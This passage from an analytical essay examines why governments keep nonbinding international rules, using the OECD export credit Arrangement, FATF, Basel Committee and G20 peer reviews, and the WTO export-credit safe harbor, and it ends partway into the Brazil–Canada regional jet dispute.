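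Moravcsik considers and rejects the possibility that France agreed to stricter rules because of strain on its own budget, without any American pressure. Growing deficits made export credit a political issue in France and Britain in 1984 and 1985. But the British government had always opposed subsidies, and the debate there was about whether to use them in retaliation. The French government announced cuts only in September 1985 and remained a strong supporter of tied aid. If France's concessions went further than the change in its preferences, outside pressure is the more likely cause.

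This argument depends on knowing what governments privately wanted, which Moravcsik infers from their opening positions, internal documents and interviews. Some of the officials he interviewed worked at the US Treasury and had reason to think well of their own strategy. Even so, the sequence of threats and reforms fits his account better than one in which every government recognized an existing common interest, because the United States helped to create that interest by making the alternative worse.

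This pressure explains agreement on the rules better than it explains everyday compliance. An agency that reluctantly accepted a higher interest rate in 1983 still had to decide, sale by sale, whether to charge it. Each sale was too small to justify a threat from Washington, so something closer to the agencies' daily work must also help explain why they routinely complied.

### Levit's objection and the case for procedure

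Levit accepts that the cost of subsidies brought the governments together, but argues it does not explain why they stayed. As evidence, she reprints Moravcsik's figures for the gap between market interest rates and the rates at which export credit agencies lent. A positive gap is roughly the subsidy on each loan, in percentage points, while a negative gap means the agency charged more than the market.

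| | 1972 | 1973 | 1977 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| West Germany | 2 | 3.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| United States | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subsidies became much more expensive in 1973, when the talks began. They then became cheaper in France, West Germany and Japan, and somewhat cheaper in Britain. By 1977 the West German and Japanese agencies were not subsidizing interest at all on this measure. The governments still reached the Consensus in 1976 and the Arrangement in 1978. If they had cooperated only to save money, they should have had less reason to cooperate as the cost fell.

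The objection is serious for the simplest version of the interest view, but less decisive than Levit suggests. She writes that costs fell to their earlier levels or below everywhere except Britain, but the American gap was the same in 1977 as in 1973 and doubled the next year. The figures also measure the subsidy per dollar lent rather than the total subsidy, and lending grew rapidly over the decade. A treasury that halves its subsidy per dollar while lending twice as much saves nothing. Finance ministers who remembered 1973 may also have wanted limits in place before rates rose again, as they soon did. Levit herself says the later spike in interest rates helped persuade even high-rate countries that subsidies had to end.

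The British figures also count against the simple game. With subsidies as expensive as in Levit's British example, Britain should have abandoned them without waiting for anyone else, but the gap stayed at six percentage points or more through 1978. Perhaps the British government valued exports more highly than the game assumes, or feared what a sudden withdrawal would do to its manufacturers. Either way, a model with one contract and two choices leaves out much of what influenced governments.

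Levit's alternative explanation is the Arrangement's design. It draws on the work of Abram and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of international law. They thought that governments usually mean to keep their agreements, and that compliance can be managed through clear rules, shared information and regular revision. The Chayeses were writing about treaties, but Levit argues that the same methods work without one, and that a nonbinding text even makes revision easier.

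Precise rules are an important part of this design. The Participants specified the government bond, its maturity and the margin to add when setting interest rates. An official can therefore check a competitor's rate in a few minutes, and an agency that undercuts the prescribed rate cannot plead a misunderstanding. If the Arrangement required only "market-oriented" rates, every agency could defend its own estimate of the market. Precision also supports matching, since a rival has to recognize an easier offer before it can answer it.

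But agencies can also see from precise rules exactly where the rules stop. Levit reports allegations that some governments were moving business to market windows or to "untied" aid. Such aid does not formally oblige the recipient to buy from the donor, though both may understand that it will. So an agency can follow every rule on export credits while its government subsidizes the same exporter in another way.

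Automatic adjustment, as in the monthly interest formula, gave members fewer chances to block a change or demand something in return. Under the 2003 rules, a country also moved to a different repayment category automatically once its new World Bank income classification had lasted two years. The Participants could save their meetings for new problems, such as risk premiums.

The group's small size also helped. In 2003, 23 of the 49 countries with export credit agencies were Participants, counting EU members separately. The same officials met repeatedly, and some who had represented governments went on to chair the group or work for the OECD secretariat. Eero Timonen, who took part in the tied aid negotiations, recalled that five people wrote the first draft of the Helsinki package in a day, then had a sauna, dinner and drinks. His account suggests that the negotiators were friends, but it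 is weaker evidence that their friendship affected lending, partly because it appears in an OECD anniversary volume by people who had helped run the Arrangement.

Levit places particular weight on the fact that export credit agencies, sometimes alongside finance ministries, wrote the rules that would govern their own loans. When a foreign ministry signs a human rights treaty, by contrast, local police forces that had no part in the talks have to carry it out. The agencies knew what their computer systems, staff and customers could handle, and were unlikely to agree to rules they could not apply. In some countries, the negotiators and the lenders are less closely matched. OECD's *Export credits* notes that some agencies are private companies acting on a government's behalf, and in the United States Ex-Im Bank and the Treasury sometimes disagreed about who should decide.

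Moravcsik's account of France suggests a danger in this arrangement. An agency that does not have to raise the money it spends may prefer weak rules, and one that writes its own rules will probably comply with them. High compliance could then be a sign of weak rules. But agencies sometimes favor limits. EKF, the Danish export credit agency, called in *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a new credit war* for a renewed commitment to prevent a credit war like that of the 1970s. Denmark is a small lender, so its agency has good reason to want limits on competitors with more money.

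Levit most admires the Arrangement's tolerance of derogations, or departures from its rules. She believes that this tolerance kept governments from becoming disenchanted and leaving, and that repeated derogations showed the other members which rules needed changing. Her argument is plausible for the years she studied, but the Arrangement has outlasted the derogation procedure.

Levit also suggests that governments accepted market interest rates and minimum premiums because they could back out if the experiment failed, and that a treaty might have deterred them. She presents this as a presumption and cites no government that said it would have refused a binding version. Still, the group introduced these rules gradually, which is consistent with wanting members to try a rule before depending on it.

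### The compliance index

Levit built a compliance index from 0 to 4 to test whether agencies kept the rules. Interest rates, repayment terms, the size of the loan and risk premiums each count for one point. Two of these categories contain several rules. Repayment terms, for instance, cover the length of the loan, the date repayment begins and the schedule of installments, each worth a third of a point.

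Levit and two research assistants read the agencies' websites and annual reports, along with an OECD guide to national export credit systems. Each classified every agency separately, and then they settled their disagreements. An agency received full credit for a rule if it explicitly said that it followed the rule, and 75 percent if compliance seemed probable. It received 25 percent if the information was unavailable and nothing if it appeared not to comply. The calculation excluded rules that did not apply, such as the interest floor for an agency that makes no direct loans.

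The Participants averaged 3.4 in 2003, and most scored 3.8 or more. A selected group of non-Participants averaged 3.0. Levit also scored the G7 countries, which provided at least 85 percent of official export credit, at intervals from 1982 and found averages between 3.4 and 3.8. She scored each year against the rules then in force. The earlier scores exclude premiums because the Participants had not yet agreed on a minimum, so she rescaled them to the same four-point scale.

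Levit could not examine individual loans, which agencies keep confidential to protect exporters. She defends her use of promotional material by arguing that customers prefer generous terms, so an agency has little reason to advertise limits that it does not observe. That argument is reasonable for an agency's standard products but less reassuring for a very large sale, where a government may be willing to make an exception that never appears on a website.

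She can say more about Ex-Im Bank, where she was a lawyer from 1998 to 2000. She attended hundreds of credit committee meetings and dozens of board sessions, and recalls no standard export credit that fell outside the rules. Her account is closer to evidence about actual loans than anything in the index. But it is a former employee's recollection of one agency over about two years, and the US government had pressed for stricter rules since the 1970s.

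Some scores depend heavily on how the index treats missing information. New Zealand received 2.4, mainly because Levit could not find its policies on interest rates, the start of repayment and the down payment. Under Levit's weights, its score would be 3.75 if it fully complied on all three and about 1.9 if it complied with none. The index therefore measures how much an agency publishes as well as how it behaves. Levit makes a similar point about the low scores of New Zealand, Greece and Spain.

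Under the same weights, an agency can score well by making a general promise. If an agency said that it followed the Arrangement but gave no details, Levit classed it as probably complying with every rule. Such an agency would score 3.0, also the average for the selected non-Participants. Some of those non-Participants did give details, so the match may be a coincidence, but a score of 3.0 requires little evidence of restraint.

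The comparison between members and outsiders is also incomplete. Levit identified about 26 agencies outside the group but left out many that did not comply, especially in Latin America. She kept outsiders that belonged to the OECD or were applying to join the EU, as well as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The average of 3.0 therefore describes outsiders with unusually close ties to the members. Including the rest would have widened the gap between members and outsiders. A wider gap would not by itself show that membership caused the difference, because governments that already wanted to follow the rules were more likely to join.

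Levit also excludes tied aid and the special rules for ships, aircraft and other sectors. These omissions are serious because tied aid was the most attractive alternative once the Participants had restricted cheap loans, and Ex-Im Bank alone guaranteed more than $3.5 billion in exports of Boeing aircraft in 2002. Levit also treats a notified derogation as compliance, so an agency could have granted such exceptions and still counted as fully compliant.

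The index's largest limitation is that it measures compliance, not effect. In January 1983, Ex-Im Bank cut its interest rates to the Arrangement's minimum, and its chairman told a House subcommittee that this removed the last difference between its rates and those of its competitors. The bank had been charging more than the rules required, so it complied both before and after the cut. The minimum had become a target and the bank had become more generous, but Levit gives it a compliance score of 3.7 for both 1982 and 1987.

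The minimum premiums introduced in 1999 are better evidence that a rule changed behavior. Ex-Im Bank already had its own system for pricing risk, and its staff at first resisted the new one. Management insisted on the change because of the bank's commitments at the OECD, and required every employee to attend training on the new fees. Without the Arrangement, the bank would have had no obvious reason to replace a system its staff preferred. This is a single case, but it shows an agency changing its routine work to fit a nonbinding rule.

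More recently, agencies have reduced the effect of the rules without necessarily breaking them. *Using official export support in a crisis*, by the European development policy think tank ECDPM, reports that medium- and long-term lending under the Arrangement has declined since 2012. Over the same period, the Participants' governments have provided more support through channels the rules do not cover, such as investment insurance and development finance. This shift could occur even with a perfect score on Levit's index.

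### What each explanation accounts for

Shared interest explains the turning points better than procedure does. The talks began when subsidies became expensive, and the Participants tightened the interest-rate rules after rates had risen sharply. Moravcsik's account of national institutions and American pressure also explains who resisted and why they eventually gave way. The procedures Levit describes cannot explain those concessions, because a consensus rule lets any government refuse indefinitely.

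Procedure better explains the years in between, when subsidies were cheaper and governments were more tempted to undercut a rival. A government that can check and match a competitor's offer does not need large savings or much patience to keep its word. Levit notes that the legal scholar Andrew Guzman expected nonbinding commitments to be less durable than treaties because breaking them does less damage to a government's reputation. But she found no sign of decline in the G7 scores over two decades.

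These scores do not show that procedure mattered more than interest, though Levit concludes that it did. The G7 countries already scored within the same high range in 1982, before the Participants had an automatic interest-rate formula. The formula may have helped them accept stricter rules later, but it cannot explain why they complied before it existed. Notice and matching were available throughout the period, and so was the common interest in avoiding a subsidy race. Because neither these possible causes nor compliance changed much, we cannot tell from the record which cause mattered more.

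The compliance scores are even harder to interpret because governments adopt the rules by consensus. Governments that can veto any rule should mostly comply with the ones they accept, even if the procedures for notice and matching do little. But the rules they accepted in 1997 were far stricter than those of 1978, and anyone who thinks compliance was easy has to explain why governments kept agreeing to tighten them.

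Governments outside the Arrangement offer a rough comparison because they had no part in writing its rules. US Treasury officials told Moravcsik in 1987 that newly industrializing countries outside the OECD were following the minimum interest rates, usually informally. Levit found that many outsiders had practical reasons to comply. If a turbine contained American and Mexican parts, for example, Ex-Im Bank could finance the whole export while its Mexican counterpart took on part of the risk, and the loan would follow the Arrangement's terms. Other governments wanted to join the EU, which required them to adopt the rules. Many Latin American agencies lacked an equally strong incentive and did not comply. Some governments therefore followed the rules for their own advantage without being members. Levit gives no example of procedures getting a government to comply when it had nothing to gain.

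## Does peer review make governments keep nonbinding promises?

Export credit agencies watch each other because they compete for the same sales. Governments that make other kinds of promises often have no rival with a reason to watch them. If a government promises to make its banks report suspicious payments and never checks that they do, other governments may not find out for years. In peer review, member governments regularly examine each other's conduct against an agreed standard. The Arrangement's own regular reviews are narrower and mostly concern whether the rules need changing.

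Supporters of peer review think a promise lasts when other governments check whether it is being kept and a bad report has consequences, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues, criticism at home or lost business abroad. If they are right, governments could make a nonbinding agreement more durable even in fields where complying doesn't save every member money.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best test of this view because it has gone further than most such bodies in attaching consequences to a bad report. The G7 countries and a few others created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Its 40 Recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. They are not a treaty, and governments carry them out through their own laws. FATF has 38 member countries and territories, although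 it suspended Russia in February 2023, and most other governments have accepted the standards through nine regional bodies.

### A mutual evaluation, step by step

FATF calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how FATF schedules and staffs them. FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before the assessors visit and normally confirms the team at least four months before. The team usually has five experts volunteered by their countries, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. The secretariat tries to find people who know the language and type of legal system of the country under review.

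The country first assesses itself, sending the assessors its laws and regulations along with evidence that they work, such as figures on prosecutions and confiscated property. The assessors can ask for any other document they consider necessary. They then spend about ten working days in the country questioning the people who run the system. The visit to the United States, which has an unusually large and complicated financial sector, lasted from 9 to 27 March 2026.

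The assessors rate the country's laws separately from its results. For technical compliance, they check whether the country has the laws and powers that each of the 40 Recommendations requires, and rate it from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves eleven outcomes and rate each from high to low. A country that makes companies record their real owners by law would improve its rating for technical compliance, but it should do badly on effectiveness if the police still cannot find out who is behind a shell company.

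At least 27 weeks must pass between the visit and the plenary, the members' meeting that decides on the report. During that time, reviewers from outside the team check the draft, and the country comments on it and meets the assessors to argue about the ratings. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the assessors alone decide which ratings to propose, but the plenary makes the final decision on the report. In the American case, the 27 weeks ended on 2 October 2026. The plenary adopted the report that month, and FATF published it on 1 December.

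The country then has to act on the findings. In the current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, it receives a list of the most important changes and a deadline for making them (FATF, 2026). Countries with larger problems go into "enhanced follow-up", the more intensive of two reporting tracks.

FATF can also put a country on a public list. A country with serious weaknesses normally has a year to correct them. If it does not, FATF draws up an action plan, asks for a high-level political commitment to carry it out, and places the country under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. The country then reports regularly to a regional group and leaves the list only after another visit and a consensus decision by the plenary.

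Governments that make too little progress or refuse to cooperate may end up on the black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco were off the grey list after the October plenary, while Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. Of those three, FATF asks governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

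### Does listing change laws and bank lending?

Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that banks and investors enforce FATF's standards. A bank in London may examine payments from a listed country more closely, charge more to handle them or stop dealing with some of that country's banks. Companies in the listed country then lose business and press their government to satisfy FATF.

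Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. Her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, describes officials and industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand who pushed for new laws because they feared their countries would be listed. An official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of listing had focused attention like "a gun to the head". This is fairly strong evidence that listing, or the threat of it, gets laws passed, although some of these governments might have acted anyway.

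The evidence that listing reduces cross-border bank lending is more contested. Using quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks. That estimate uses only ten countries and 656 observations, because many countries lacked figures for inflation, debt and other variables in her model. Without those variables, the model can include all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed, for a total of 2,680 observations, but the estimated fall shrinks to about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

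A newer statistical method, applied to listings through 2020, also shows no clear effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. These results don't rule out an effect. The estimate for bank lending is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise, a range that includes Morse's original figure.

Two studies do find that grey-listing reduces capital inflows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated an average reduction of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate was much smaller. Using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, they found that inflows of bank payments and capital fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country with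 an annual output of $100 billion.

The effect of a FATF listing is hard to isolate, mainly because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which may lose foreign money for other reasons. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to address this in two ways. They used machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for, then compared each country's inflows around the time of listing with an estimate of what they would have been without it. They also looked for a sudden break in inflows when FATF published its decision, since a country's institutions are unlikely to deteriorate at exactly that moment. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the break. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

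The sudden break is the better evidence that the list itself matters. But much of the data is quarterly, and other events in the same three months could have affected a country's finances. The study also covers only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived through informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency. The evidence makes it reasonable to conclude that grey-listing has some financial cost in many countries, but it doesn't support a single estimate of that cost.

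Banks' practices suggest that the damage from being on FATF's lists may be smaller than governments fear. Banks check customers against many lists, some from governments and some from private companies that sell detailed information about individual clients. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions refers to FATF's lists. The threat of being listed may still work as long as governments believe in it, because a government that overestimates the damage may pass a law to avoid it.

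### Laws without enforcement

A government can satisfy much of a review by passing laws it does not intend to enforce, and FATF's findings give some reason to worry about this. In 2022 FATF reported that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations had risen from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent, but it was much less positive about results. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the problems FATF identified included a lack of effective systems for revealing who owns companies and weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting money laundering.

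Experiments on banks support the same conclusion. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman contacted banks around the world, posing as customers whose requests should have aroused suspicion. Many banks were willing to help. Some messages named FATF while asking for services that would break its rules, but naming it did not significantly change whether banks complied with the rules. Banks in the leading financial centers were among the worst offenders.

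Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whose work Lagarda and Verastegui summarize, argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. A small finance ministry has few lawyers and investigators. If they spend two years drafting the laws FATF asks for, they have less time for the cases that matter most locally, and the country also bears the financial cost of being listed. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their own results concern financial pressure and do not establish whether money laundering fell.

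FATF partly addresses the gap between passing laws and using them by rating effectiveness separately. The ratings publicly show which countries have passed laws without using them, and much of what outsiders know about the gap comes from FATF's reports. In the current round, FATF has put more weight on results and shortened the time between evaluations. But assessors who visit for two weeks can count prosecutions far more easily than they can estimate how much dirty money passed through a country's banks. The evidence that peer review affects crime is therefore still much weaker than the evidence that it affects legislation.

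### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision runs peer reviews without a blacklist. Its members are central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions, and its best-known standards set the minimum capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. The standards have no legal force until members adopt them at home. The EU does this mainly through legislation, while American and British regulators mostly issue rules under powers they already have.

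Regulators can quietly make concessions to banks under capital standards because the minimum is a percentage of a bank's "risk-weighted" assets, in which safer loans count for less. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method but $50 billion by its own model. With a minimum of 8 percent, it needs $8 billion of capital by the standard method but only $4 billion by its own. The final part of the Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, limits this advantage by requiring the bank to count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, which would raise its minimum to $5.8 billion. A regulator that wanted to favor its banks could omit this floor and still truthfully say that it requires 8 percent.

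The committee set up its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012 to find such gaps. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a team drawn mostly from other members compares domestic regulations with the Basel text and considers how much each difference matters. It then grades the regulations as compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant. Before October 2025, the third grade was called "materially non-compliant", according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022).

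These reviews have led members to change their rules, especially when the change was easy. Members can get credit for fixing gaps during the assessment. Brazilian and Swiss regulators both fixed gaps this way in 2013, and the committee graded their capital rules compliant.

The EU responded differently to a worse result. In 2014 the committee graded its capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because European banks did not have to hold capital against certain losses on derivatives they had sold to companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept that exemption when it revised its capital law in 2024, so European legislators were evidently willing to accept a bad grade from fellow regulators.

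More recent grades have been higher, but they concern less disputed standards. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain received the second-highest grade for both its stable funding rules and its large-exposure rules, which limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower. Risk & Compliance reports that the United States had already received the same grades.

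The final Basel III rules have been much harder to get adopted. Members originally agreed to apply them from January 2022 and then allowed themselves another year because of the pandemic. The three largest Western banking jurisdictions all missed the later date:

| | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Has applied most of the rules since January 2025, but postponed those on trading risk to January 2027 |
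| Britain | Plans to apply most of them from January 2027 |
| United States | Has no final rule |

American regulators proposed a version of the Basel III rules in July 2023 that they expected to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned against it, and the regulators never adopted it. British regulators then postponed their own rules, partly to see what the United States would do, and the EU gave a similar reason for delaying its rules on trading risk. Both worried that their banks would lose business to American competitors.

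Peer review has so far had little chance to prevent these delays. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP* page, assessments of the new risk-weighting rules began in 2025, more than seven years after members agreed on the rules. It is unclear how much an earlier review would have helped, because everyone already knew that the United States had not acted, and more information can't reassure a British regulator when an American rival really does face a weaker rule.

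### The G20's fossil fuel reviews

The G20's reviews of fossil fuel subsidies were even weaker. In 2009 G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" subsidies over the medium term, but they never agreed on which subsidies were inefficient, so each government could decide for itself. Several, including Britain and Saudi Arabia, reported that they had no inefficient subsidies.

Some governments later volunteered for peer review. China and the United States published theirs in 2016, followed by Germany and Mexico in 2017 and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. Each government under review wrote a report on its subsidies and invited other countries and the OECD to comment. The reviewers gave no grades and could not require reform.

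In the peer review, the United States and China disclosed more than they had to. The United States identified 16 subsidies that it considered inefficient, and China identified nine. But most of the American subsidies were tax breaks that only Congress could repeal, and Congress had made no promise to the G20. It has kept the best known of them, which lets oil and gas companies deduct many drilling costs immediately. Participation was also voluntary, so governments that preferred not to discuss their subsidies did not take part.

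### Which parts of a review do the work

The three programs differ in what reviewers can measure, what they can see and what happens after a bad report.

| | FATF | Basel Committee | G20 fossil fuel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed yardstick | 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes | Detailed capital and liquidity standards | None for "inefficient" |
| Evidence | Self-assessment, documents and a visit | Published regulations and discussions with regulators | Mainly the government's own report |
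| Published result | Ratings and public lists | Grades | Report without grades |
| Cost of a bad result | Closer checks by foreign banks and possible loss of inflows | Mostly embarrassment | Very little |

An agreed standard seems indispensable. Without one, the G20's reviewers could disagree with a government but not show that it had broken its promise, and a government with large subsidies could report that it had none. Access to evidence matters most when a promise concerns conduct inside a country. Anyone can read a bank regulation, but an outsider needs help from officials to learn whether the police use the powers a law gives them.

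Publishing a peer review lets people outside the review react to it. A foreign bank can respond to a published rating, and the domestic opposition can quote it. Publication may also make governments more defensive, since they have more reason to fight over the wording of a report that anyone can read.

Whether a review also needs a penalty seems to depend on how difficult compliance is. Basel members corrected small gaps to get a better grade, but the EU kept an exemption that its legislators valued, and the United States delayed rules that its banks opposed. FATF's history also suggests that embarrassment was not always enough. Its founders rejected blacklists, and it relied on peer pressure for its first eleven years, but it began naming countries in 2000 and has revised the process several times since. Three programs that differ in many other ways cannot settle the question, but none of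 them provides a clear case of a government making a difficult change solely to avoid embarrassment.

### Large states can live with a bad report

A penalty that works by limiting access to foreign finance does the most harm to countries that need that finance. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows occurred mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. FATF has never put a G7 country on the grey list. Better laws and more capable institutions partly explain this, but foreign banks would also find it far harder to reduce their business with the United States than with Côte d'Ivoire.

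The 2026 evaluation of the United States illustrates the problem. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the findings at length, reports that the assessors rated nine of the eleven outcomes high or substantial. They rated the transparency of company ownership low, the same rating as in 2016. This is a serious weakness in a country whose financial system is used worldwide, because anonymous companies are among the most useful tools for laundering money.

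The 2016 rating seemed to help for a time. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Congress gave compliance with international standards as one of its reasons. Companies began reporting in January 2024, and the Treasury received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026, five months after FATF's assessors visited and before the plenary considered their report. The original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, but the Treasury now expects reports from fewer than 12,000 foreign companies a year.

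The decision also removed a database that American banks had hoped to use to check their customers (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to complete a set of reforms, including removing the exemption for American owners. Because it has good ratings on most outcomes, the country is not close to being grey-listed. According to Pycraft, the headline of the Treasury's announcement was about FATF recognizing how effective the American system was.

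Peer review has some influence on large states. The 2016 rating gave supporters of the American law an argument, which can matter when a legislature is already divided. But the law depended on continued domestic support. Once a new administration decided that the reporting rules burdened business, FATF could record the change and ask for its reversal, but it had no penalty that the United States had much reason to fear.

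## When nonbinding rules become binding law

Governments can give a nonbinding rule legal force by writing it into a treaty, a domestic statute or EU law, as they have done with the Basel standards on bank capital. Lawyers call this hardening. It happened to the Arrangement almost at once. An agency that offers an unusually cheap loan may be breaking EU law or exposing its government to a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Arrangement's long life may therefore owe less to voluntary compliance than the label "gentlemen's agreement" suggests.

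The rival view is that the Arrangement has lasted because the Participants never made it a treaty. Levit quotes John Ray, who worked for the secretariat and recalled that the founders chose the title "Arrangement" to avoid suggesting a formal agreement. The Participants could therefore rewrite the interest rate rules four times between 1983 and 1994 without sending any version to their legislatures. By comparison, amending the WTO's founding treaty can require two thirds of its members to accept the change.

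### How the EU and the United States wrote the rules into law

The European Community made the whole Arrangement binding on its members through a Council decision of 4 April 1978, the month the Arrangement took effect. A more recent EU regulation includes the Arrangement's text as an annex. When the Participants change their rules, the European Commission can replace the annex without starting a new law. It did so in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/179* (2018), where the annex still describes the Arrangement as a "Gentlemen's Agreement". For a French or German agency, that description is now part of a binding law. If the agency ignores the rules, the Commission can take its government to the EU's Court of Justice.

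The Arrangement covers 37 countries, counting EU members separately, and EU law makes it binding on 27 of them. But that law governs only what EU members do. The EU's promise to Japan or the United States remains nonbinding, and neither country could sue if the EU withdrew.

The US Congress has written only some of the Arrangement's rules into law. Ex-Im Bank may guarantee or insure no more than 85 percent of the value of a medium-term export contract. Its tied aid must follow the Arrangement's procedures, and the interest on its direct loans must be consistent with "international agreements". Levit infers that Congress had the Arrangement in mind because it added the interest requirement in 1978. Congress also lets the bank depart from the rules to respond to foreign governments that break or avoid them.

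### The WTO safe harbor, step by step

The WTO's subsidies agreement is a binding treaty that took effect in 1995. According to Jennekens and Klasen in *How “safe” is the WTO “safe haven”?*, the treaty defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that leaves the recipient better off than the market would. The treaty prohibits outright any subsidy given on condition that the recipient exports.

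Levit's example of a gas turbine exported to Brazil shows why export lenders need an exemption. Suppose a commercial bank would charge the Brazilian buyer 8 percent, while Ex-Im Bank lends at 4.75 percent, the Arrangement's minimum in late 2003. The loan is a financial contribution, the buyer gains from the lower rate, and Ex-Im Bank lends only because the turbine is an export. Without an exemption, the loan would be illegal even though it follows the Arrangement.

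The exemption is in the second paragraph of item (k) in the treaty's first annex. An export credit is not a prohibited subsidy if it conforms to the "interest rates provisions" of a particular international undertaking on export credits. The drafters described this undertaking without naming it, as one to which at least twelve of the treaty's original members belonged on 1 January 1979, or its successor. Only the Arrangement fits that description. A country outside the Arrangement can also use the exemption if it applies those provisions in practice.

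WTO panels have found that, to conform, a lender must charge at least the Arrangement's minimum interest rate for the currency and follow the rules that support that minimum. Without those rules, a government could make up for the higher rate by waiving the down payment or allowing twenty years for repayment. For the turbine, Ex-Im Bank would also have to collect 15 percent up front, keep to the repayment limit and charge at least the minimum risk premium. If another country challenged the loan, the United States would have to prove that it had met these conditions.

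Guarantees and insurance fall outside the exemption because the Arrangement sets no minimum interest rate for them. If Ex-Im Bank guaranteed a commercial loan for the turbine, the test would instead be whether the premiums its guarantee program charges cover the program's long-term costs and losses, under item (j). The panels were also concerned that exempting guarantees would be unfair to poorer countries. A guarantee lets a buyer borrow at close to the guaranteeing government's own rate, and rich governments usually borrow more cheaply than poor ones, so rich countries could have offered terms that poorer countries could not match. Jennekens and Klasen describe guarantees and insurance as the most relevant form of official support, so much of what the Arrangement regulates lies outside the safe harbor.

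The panel rulings of 2000 to 2002 produced the following results.

| Type of support | Within the safe harbor? |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rate official loan of two years or more, on the Arrangement's standard terms | Yes |
| The same loan under an exception that the Arrangement permits | Yes |
| Loan that matches another government's permitted exception | Yes |
| Loan on easier terms than the Arrangement allows (a derogation) | No |
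| Loan that matches another government's derogation | No |
| Guarantee or insurance | No |

The exclusion of matched derogations damaged the Arrangement most, because it weakened the threat to match. The United States and the European Communities argued that matching should keep its protection, but the panels disagreed. They reasoned that if one government's illegal loan made every equally cheap loan lawful, the exemption would restrain nobody. Countries outside the group also had no right to see the offers that Participants reported to each other, so they could not have used matching on equal terms. The injured government can still bring a WTO case, but the buyer will have chosen its turbine long before a panel rules.

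Brazil raised a different objection in the dispute over its aircraft loans, which a WTO panel decided in *Brazil* (2001). It argued that the exemption referred to the 1992 version of the Arrangement, the one in force when the treaty began, because otherwise a few rich countries could change the treaty's effect to suit themselves without asking the other members. The panel agreed that the Participants had this power in practice but found nothing absurd in it. The drafters had referred to a successor undertaking, knew that the Participants revised their rules often, and may have thought them the best experts on the subject. If the Participants abused their position, the other WTO members could renegotiate the exemption.

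A government's duties under a binding treaty thus depend partly on a nonbinding text that eleven Participants can revise. This weakens the contrast between the two views of why the Arrangement has survived, because the Participants have had some of the legal backing of a treaty while remaining free to amend their own rules.

### The fight over regional jets

In the late 1990s, Brazil and Canada each had a large maker of regional jets, Embraer and Bombardier, and both governments helped their company's customers pay for the planes. Brazil used a program called PROEX. When an airline borrowed money to buy an Embraer jet, the Brazilian treasury paid the lender part of the interest, up to 2.5 percentage points a year on a ten-year loan. On a $20 million loan repaid in equal installments every six months, the maximum subsidy would total about $2.6 million over the ten years. Brazil, which was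 outside the Arrangement, argued that it was only offsetting the official support Embraer's competitors received.

Canada, a Participant, lent to Bombardier's customers through its Export Development Corporation. Some of the money came from the Canada Account, which the trade minister could use for deals considered in the national interest. Canada also subsidized the aircraft industry's technology.

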